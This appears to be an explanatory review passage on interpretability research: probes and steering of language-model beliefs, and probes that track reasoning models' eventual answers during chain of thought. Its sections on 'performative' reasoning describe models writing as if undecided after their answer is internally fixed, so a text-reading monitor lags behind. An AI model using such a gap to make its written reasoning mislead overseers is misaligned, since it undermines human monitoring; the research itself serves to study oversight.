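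The experiment concerns the mean and width of a list, but it shows why a single score could miss part of a change in belief. Soon after the switch, a probe for the mean would make the update look finished, although the model's uncertainty stayed unusually high for much longer.

### Local probes

Because the line is curved, a single linear probe may not be able to read the mean along its whole length. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe with a separate weight vector for each of nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. It identified the correct mean in 87% of cases at the first layer and 99% at the last. The weight vectors changed gradually from one mean to the next, and they could approximate the vector for 350 by combining those for 300 and 400. They call this family of related probes a *linear field probe*.

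Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe at the first layer to distinguish two neighbouring means, 300 and 350. It transferred poorly to other neighbouring pairs, and its accuracy fell the further those pairs were from the training data. They conclude that no single direction works everywhere.

Poor transfer from neighbouring pairs shows that a locally trained probe can't be trusted elsewhere, but a direction fitted on all the means together might still rank them correctly. For example, suppose the means lie on a half-circle, with the smallest value at (1, 0), the next at (0.87, 0.5), and so on round to (−0.87, 0.5) and (−1, 0). The vertical coordinate rises between the first two values, so a probe trained on them could learn "higher means larger". That probe would get the last two values backwards, because the vertical coordinate falls between them. Yet the direction (−1, 0) ranks all the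 values correctly. Ying and colleagues made the same point about truth probes trained on one domain.

### Halfway between two beliefs

If beliefs lie on a curve, moving an activation in a straight line from one belief to another takes it off the curve. Sarfati and colleagues tested how this affects the output. They took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300, aiming for a prediction with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation of 100.

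There are two natural benchmarks for what "halfway" should mean. One is to average the two sets of probabilities. This gives a mean of 500 and a variance equal to the original variance plus the squared distance of each mean from 500:

standard deviation = √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224.

The resulting prediction peaks at 300 and 700 and gives numbers near 500 a fairly low probability. This shape reflects uncertainty about which of the two distributions is correct.

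The other benchmark is to average the log-probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Ignoring constants, the log-probability of x is −(x − 300)²/(2 × 100²) in one distribution and −(x − 700)²/(2 × 100²) in the other. Because

½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 200²,

and the last term is the same for every x, the average is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. It expresses confidence that the answer is in between.

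Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that when a vector feeds directly into next-token probabilities, moving it in a straight line averages the log-probabilities, which favours outputs that are plausible at both endpoints. In an image model, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured a black-and-white dog. Averaging the probabilities themselves requires a different, usually curved path.

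This suggests that straight-line steering at the last layer should have produced a standard deviation near 100. Sarfati and colleagues instead found a large variance when the mean reached 500, so the output was wider than the log-probability benchmark and in that respect more like the average of the probabilities. But the output didn't necessarily have two humps, since one broad hump could have the same standard deviation.

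The final normalisation doesn't explain the extra width either. The midpoint of two equally long vectors is shorter than both, so normalisation lengthens it. This increases the differences between log-probabilities, which should make the prediction narrower. A more likely reason is that the model's predictions aren't exactly normal distributions. In a normal distribution with σ = 100, the log-probability is 2 below the peak at 200 from the mean and 8 below at 400. Averaging the log-probabilities of two such distributions, centred at 300 and 700, gives −2 at 500 and −4 at 300 and 700, which leaves a clear peak at 500. If the model's log-probabilities never fell more than 4 below the peak, the average at 300 and 700 would also be −2, and the prediction would be broad and nearly flat.

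When the researchers instead moved the activation along the curve through the average activations for the intermediate means, the output kept a standard deviation close to 100, consistent with the log-probability benchmark. They also steered with the probes' weights. Following a straight line between the weight vectors for 300 and 700 again distorted the output. Gradually changing the direction to match the local probes preserved the output's width, but only for means between 300 and 500.

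*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. Steering along the loop moved the model's answer through neighbouring days in order. Steering along a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle an unrelated token sometimes became more probable than any day. The same happened with months, letters and ages. Distances along the curves in activation space correlated with distances between the model's outputs at 0.89 or higher, compared with 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distances.

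Steering along a curve succeeds partly by construction, because the curve passes through the average activation for each intermediate answer. Steering to one of those points mostly restores an activation that the model would normally have when giving that answer. The straight line, by contrast, was drawn using only the two ends. Wurgaft and colleagues provide better evidence by working in the opposite direction. They searched for activations that would make the output change naturally from one answer to another, and the resulting path followed the curve in activation space.

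These results apply less directly to truth. A yes-or-no claim has only two answers, so any belief about it is a single probability between 0 and 1. Averaging probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.7, and averaging their log-odds gives 0.75, but moving from 0.5 to 0.9 passes through the same beliefs with either method. Steering along a truth direction can still push activations into regions that never occur naturally, but it can't produce the wrong kind of belief, as steering from 300 to 700 can. Curved manifolds matter more for questions with many possible answers, such as a date or a quantity.

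### Belief paths through stories

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used short stories, which are much closer to ordinary text than lists of numbers are. After each sentence, they prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reversed when he rescued them.

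Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations at the end of each sentence, before the model was asked about emotions. At layer 9, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was also 0.09 for six genres, and it was 0.11 for six unrelated concepts. The activations therefore contain information about a story's mood while the model is reading it, which makes it less likely that the question itself creates the ratings.

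*Stories in Space* also compressed the ratings and the activations into two-dimensional maps. Emotions that were close together in one map tended to be close in the other (r = 0.92), and the arrangement resembled one that psychologists had found in people's ratings of emotion words. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness, and such side effects were generally stronger between emotions that were close on the map (r = 0.65). Steering towards "true" might similarly affect related properties, such as how confident or well known a claim seems, but the paper didn't test this.

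Steering along a probe's weights had little effect at a single layer, because later layers undid the change. It worked only when applied across seven layers at once. Steering along the difference in means worked at one layer and had smaller side effects. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading a feature often differs from the best direction for changing it.

The ratings are a loose measure of belief. Each is an average over the model's probabilities for the answers 0 to 10, so a rating of 5 could mean that the model rates the story as moderately sad or that it splits its probability between 0 and 10. There is also no correct answer to how sad a story is after its third sentence, so researchers can't tell whether the model updated by the right amount. To apply the method to truth, they could use detective stories, in which each clue changes the probability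 that a particular suspect is guilty and the ending reveals whether the suspect is. In the rating experiments, the model only read supplied text. When it writes out its own reasoning, each sentence may reflect a change that has already happened in its activations, or may cause the next change.

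## Can a change of mind be followed while the model reasons?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before they answer. Researchers can run a probe at every point in that text and watch the probe's output change, which comes close to following a change of mind as it happens.

Most of these probes predict which answer the model will give, not whether a statement is true. The difference shows when the model is wrong. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, fitted such a probe to Qwen3-8B and examined 102 questions the model answered incorrectly. The probe's output matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time.

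This kind of probe is easy to train because the labels are the model's own final answers, which don't need fact-checking. But it can't show that the model represents its answer as true. If a prompt told the model to lie, an accurate probe would predict the lie. When the model answers correctly, the true answer and the coming answer are the same, so they are aliased in the way Jayabahu described. "Belief" in these studies therefore means the answer the model is heading towards.

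### Three readings of an unfinished answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects that mostly test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

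- An *attention probe* reads the activations for all the text so far and gives each option a probability.
- *Forced answering* cuts the reasoning short and makes the model output a letter at once.
- A *monitor*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and predicts which option the model will choose, or replies "N/A" if the text gives no sign.

If the probe and the forced answer match the model's final answer long before the monitor can identify it, the model has kept writing as though undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning.

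The comparison depends on instructing the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text leans towards an option. The gap therefore measures how much the text reveals, not how hard the final answer is to guess. On an easy question, a monitor allowed to work out the answer would probably predict the model's choice before reading any of its reasoning.

### Why one token is not enough

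An ordinary linear probe, which uses one token's activation at a time, predicted R1's final answers on MMLU with 31.9% average accuracy, compared with about 28% for guessing. An attention probe on the same layer reached 88.0%.

In its simplest form, an attention probe learns a vector q that determines how much each token counts. The weight of token t is

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ),

where hₜ is the token's activation and the sum runs over all tokens so far. The probe averages the activations with these weights and applies a linear classifier to the result.

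Suppose only the second of three tokens contains evidence for option B, with a strength of 4. If q · h is 3 for that token and 0 for the others, the weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the pooled evidence for B is about 3.6. A probe that read only the last token would detect no evidence for B.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't store its eventual answer in every token's activation. This makes sense, because most tokens only need to help produce the next few words, and later tokens can retrieve the answer through attention. The answer letters also make the task harder, since "B" stands for something different in every question.

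Pooling can make a change of mind hard to follow because the activations of earlier tokens never change and stay in the pool. If a fourth token in the example contained equally strong evidence for C and had the same q · h as the second, the probe would rate B and C equally, even if the model had abandoned B. A steady reading may therefore come from old activations. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which forecasts whether a model's final response will be harmful, describes a probe that takes the maximum over tokens instead of a weighted average. Each pooled number can then rise as the text grows but never fall.

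An attention probe is also more powerful than a linear one, so it might compute part of the answer itself. Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels as a control, and it scored 28.2%. This doesn't rule out the problem, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions. Forced answering is a better check, since the model produces the answer without a probe.

### Easy questions and hard questions

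On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues quantify this as the average difference between the slopes of the two methods' accuracy curves over the course of the reasoning. If the probe's accuracy stayed at 90% while the monitor's rose steadily from 50% to 90%, the measure would be 0.4.

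| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the two methods improve at the same rate, though one may still be more accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor. The contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in GPT-OSS than in R1.

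The researchers trained their probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, so poor transfer could have made the model's answers to the hard questions look undecided. But further training on about 20 GPQA questions hardly helped, and forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same pattern.

Smaller models seem to rely more on their reasoning to reach an answer. On MMLU, the best probe's average accuracy was 55% for a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion and 88% for the full model. Larger models can presumably recall more answers directly.

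### Do reconsiderations mark a change?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "But wait" and then change course. Boppana and colleagues tested whether these passages coincide with a change in the probe's output by having Gemini mark each backtrack, sudden realisation and reconsideration.

In one example, R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 of the chain of thought, the model turned to the differences between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. In a second example, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step. Its confidence stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

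In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU answers, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains of thought contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Changes of course were therefore about half as common when the probe was confident throughout, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's output.

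It is harder to tell whether the shift in probability comes before or after the model writes that it is reconsidering. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability between two steps, then checked the next ten steps for reconsiderations. In R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one, which would fit a model that writes about a change after it has happened. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts, which suggests that writing down a doubt may help cause the change.

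This difference between the models may not be real. R1's pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, shifts also predicted reconsiderations in a further analysis. Reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts and 35% of stretches without a shift. The results changed with the length of the window and the size of the shift, and Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between shifts and reconsiderations.

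### When does an answer become fixed?

A probe may predict an answer that later reasoning could still overturn. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied both halves of this problem in five Gemma and Qwen models that had not trained specifically as reasoning models. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning. The direction predicted the final answer best on tasks where reasoning did not improve accuracy, as the results for Gemma 2 9B show:

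| Task | AUROC for the final answer | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% and 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% and 88.6% |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% and 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% and 89.6% |

This also shows that a single token can be enough if the probe always reads the same position and each answer always means the same thing, such as "plausible". Boppana and colleagues' linear probe met neither condition.

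The early answers could still change. Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of the answers in every model, although the probe's AUROC on those questions was at least 0.988. The probe had predicted the model's answer after its own reasoning, and that reasoning tended to support the early answer.

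Steering along the direction while the model wrote also changed many answers, more than steering with a vector of equal length at right angles to it. Sometimes the model wrote a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were correct but the conclusion didn't follow. However, Cox and colleagues steered every token, including those in the answer itself, so part of the effect may have come from pushing the model towards a particular word. In the one reasoning model they tested, steering had little effect.

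#### Answers that need every step

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a small non-linear network to predict the final answer from each activation on 12 kinds of task. Their clearest case is a task in which the model counts how often a digit appears and reports whether the total is odd or even. In a model trained on these tasks, the probability of the right prediction was 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last one. The result was almost the same in Qwen3-32B, which had no special training. Neither model seems to have computed the answer ahead of its written count.

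On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the predictions improved within the first few tokens, but they were still less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore think the early signal is a rough impression, not the result of hidden reasoning.

These results help explain the contrast Boppana and colleagues found. A model can recall many MMLU answers in one pass through its layers, so they are readable early. When the answer depends on a chain of intermediate results, the model has to write them down first.

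#### The sentence that settles it

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model's answer stops changing. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the questions.

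Before the boundary, models often held another answer for a while, with an average probability of 0.69. Separate attempts at the same question tended to pass through the same temporary answers. Switches away from these answers are the best candidates for real changes of mind, because the model would have answered differently if it had stopped reasoning before the switch.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left 95% of answers the same. When they removed the text after the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, 61% of answers stayed the same. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model could still read its original reasoning up to the boundary in the first test but had no unaltered text to use in the second.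 Changing half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of answers, so the later text had some effect.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the question, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The choice of questions may explain some of this disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and early answers should be most common on those questions.

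#### Answers that exist only when asked for

Forcing a model to answer may also create the answer being measured, because a model that has no answer yet must still output one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this problem for a guessing-game experiment in which a model was supposed to keep a secret concept in mind. The model's answers drifted when researchers asked about the secret at different points, and they inferred that its hidden belief was changing. But the model may never have settled on a concept, and may have chosen one only when asked. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that their results concern the answer a model would give if forced.

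In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure commitment without forcing the model to answer. They apply the model's final conversion into word probabilities to activations from the middle of the reasoning, and count the model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3. Over nine models and seven sets of questions, this agreed with whether the text had already mentioned the correct answer on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4.4% to 91.6%, and depended more on the type of question than on the model. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss commitment to a wrong one. Mentioning the correct answer also isn't always a commitment, because the model may still be comparing options.

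### Stopping early

If a probe can tell when the answer has settled, the model could stop reasoning there and save tokens. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how confident the probe must be before the model stops. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping it at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. In both cases, accuracy was 97% of that with full reasoning.

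This works because the probe's confidence is well calibrated for R1, meaning that roughly 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so a fixed confidence threshold would stop the model too soon there.

Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe on mathematics problems to detect whether the model has no answer, a temporary one or its final one. The probe also worked on logic puzzles and science questions. It usually detected the boundary between these states within a couple of sentences but seldom at the exact sentence. On the mathematics problems, stopping GPT-OSS 20B at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

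Xu and colleagues instead used the first five tokens to decide whether the model should reason at all. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions and on none of the questions about whether a count was odd or even. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

Early stopping is good evidence that the remaining text was unnecessary for the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had finished deliberating, because a probe can also learn which questions rarely lead to a change of answer.

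### The decision or the next word?

When a model compares several candidate answers in its chain of thought, it names each in turn. Just before each name, the activation has to contain the information needed to write it. A probe for the final answer could therefore succeed by detecting the upcoming word.

Han and colleagues tested this with artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so that surface features don't reveal the answer. They used cases where the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but later answered correctly. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, they fitted two separate probes of the same type. One predicts the next candidate the model will mention, M, and the other predicts its final answer, F.

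The two probes have different chances of guessing right. With K candidates, the final answer is any one of K. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right one would succeed once in K − 1 tries. The *emission gap* subtracts these baselines:

emission gap = [accuracy(M) − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − average of 1/K].

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966 (baseline 0.234) and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221 (baseline 0.186). They therefore beat the baseline by 0.732 for the next mention and by 0.035 for the final answer, a difference of about 0.70. In Llama-3.1-8B, this difference was 0.575. Position mattered just as much when the model was about to state the right answer. A probe for F had an accuracy of 0.182 sixteen tokens before the first mention of the answer in the conclusion,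 0.857 one token before it, and 0.389 two tokens after it.

The activations may still contain information about the final answer despite the low score for F. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations, and the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. But the model may represent its answer along a different direction than the one they added.

#### The opposite result

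Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, let it reason at length, and used attention probes like Boppana and colleagues' to predict the next option it would mention and its final answer. Where these two differed, the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 0.230 and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.628. The final-answer probe already beat its baseline by 0.402 before the model had mentioned any option.

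Next-word prediction also can't explain Boppana and colleagues' "New World Order" example. If the probe had been tracking which option the model would mention next, its confidence would have shifted between the options as the model discussed each one, but it didn't change.

Neither of Han and colleagues' two results confirms or refutes the other, because the experiments differ in the model, the questions, the positions, the type of probe and whether the model used its reasoning mode. They tried to separate these factors by running both models on both kinds of question with the same method. The probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles, so the puzzle half of the comparison produced no usable results. In an exploratory run on MMLU, the results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer at the more reliable of two layers. The same model had shown the opposite order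 on the puzzles, so its weights alone can't explain the difference.

The type of probe may partly explain this. A probe that pools all the text can combine many weak signals about the final answer, which stays the same throughout a chain of thought. Pooling helps less with the next mention, which keeps changing, because most of the pooled text is irrelevant to it. Han and colleagues' first probe read a single token, which favours the next mention. Running both types of probe at the same positions would test this explanation.

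### Truth directions between sentences

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a linear direction that separates reasoning that will reach the correct answer from reasoning that won't. Probes on single attention heads were about 55% accurate when applied at arbitrary tokens and about 69% accurate when applied only at the ends of sentences. Sorting the activations into clusters and fitting a probe in each one raised accuracy to about 78%.

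Wang and colleagues conclude that models represent truth at the level of sentences, mixed with the type of reasoning, such as planning or recalling a fact. The improvement at the ends of sentences resembles Marks and Tegmark's finding that the full stop carries information about the whole statement. The gain from clustering is harder to interpret. If 78% of the reasoning in one cluster succeeds and 78% in another fails, a probe that always predicted the most common outcome in each cluster would also be 78% accurate, so that is the fair baseline for comparison.

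Their "truth" is a property of the whole attempt rather than of each sentence. An attempt that fails can contain true sentences, and one that later corrects itself can contain false ones. A probe could also do well by recognising hard questions.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, solve the labelling problem with a number puzzle. The model has to combine numbers such as 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 to reach a target such as 425, and it can undo its steps. After every step, a program can check whether the target is still reachable. This gives an exact label that can change several times in one attempt, as a study of changing beliefs requires. In a model with 3 million parameters, linear probes could detect whether the target was still reachable. Other probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They did better than chance from early on and reached an AUROC of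 about 0.94 by the end. The directions for the two properties were related but distinct, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.5.

None of the directions reliably improved the model's reasoning when the researchers steered along them, even those optimised for this purpose. Wang and colleagues' method, however, raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 69.2% to 74.8%. It steers only when the model is uncertain, and it discards the uncertain sentence and has the model write it again, so some of the improvement could come from the second attempt. The difference in means worked less well here than the version with the covariance correction, contrary to Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthful answers. But Wang and colleagues also used the direction to decide how strongly to steer each activation, and a better classifier should help with that.

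Reasoning may not require a direction shared across questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) computes a separate direction for each question by comparing activations from that question's chain of thought. It also cites evidence that copying activations from a failed chain of thought into another run can recover the correct answer. The activations can therefore contain some information about the correct answer even when the model's reasoning goes wrong.

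### What a sound measurement needs

Following a change of mind requires a frozen probe, because refitting the probe at each stage could change its output. Boppana and colleagues train a single probe on randomly shortened texts and apply it everywhere. The probe must also respond quickly when the model changes its mind. To check this, researchers could insert a decisive correction at a known point and count how many tokens the probe takes to react. They could also compare a probe that pools the whole text with one that uses only the latest part. Han and colleagues tried a 64-token window on a 7-billion-parameter version of R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe predicted the final answer with only 29.4% accuracy, against a baseline of 26.7%. Boppana and colleagues' full-text probe averaged 64.5% over the whole reasoning of the same model. The two figures are not directly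 comparable, but they suggest that much of the early signal may come from older tokens, possibly from the question itself.

A frozen truth probe could follow truth more directly. At each stage, researchers could add a statement such as "The answer is B" to a copy of the reasoning so far, record the statement's truth score and discard the copy. The original text continues without the added statement, so the measurement can't influence what the model writes next. Repeating this for every option would show whether the truth scores change together with the predicted answer.

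The readout also needs a second target at the same positions, to check whether something else could explain its output. For a probe of the final answer, the obvious choice is the next candidate answer the model will mention. For a truth probe, it is the model's final answer, and the experiment must include enough wrong final answers to distinguish the truth from what the model will say. Han and colleagues' main analysis used only correct final answers.

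Finally, an intervention has to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Cox and colleagues suggest adding the steering vector only during the reasoning and removing it before the model states its answer. If the answer still changed, the vector could not have worked by pushing the model towards a word at the last moment. The intervention also needs a test case in which it is known to work. Han and colleagues tried to change the final answer by steering at the point where the model states it, and failed in all 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from their other steering results. They also copied a whole activation from just before the mention of another candidate, which made the model name that candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% for an activation from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention,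 so the model could name a different candidate mid-reasoning and still reach the same conclusion.
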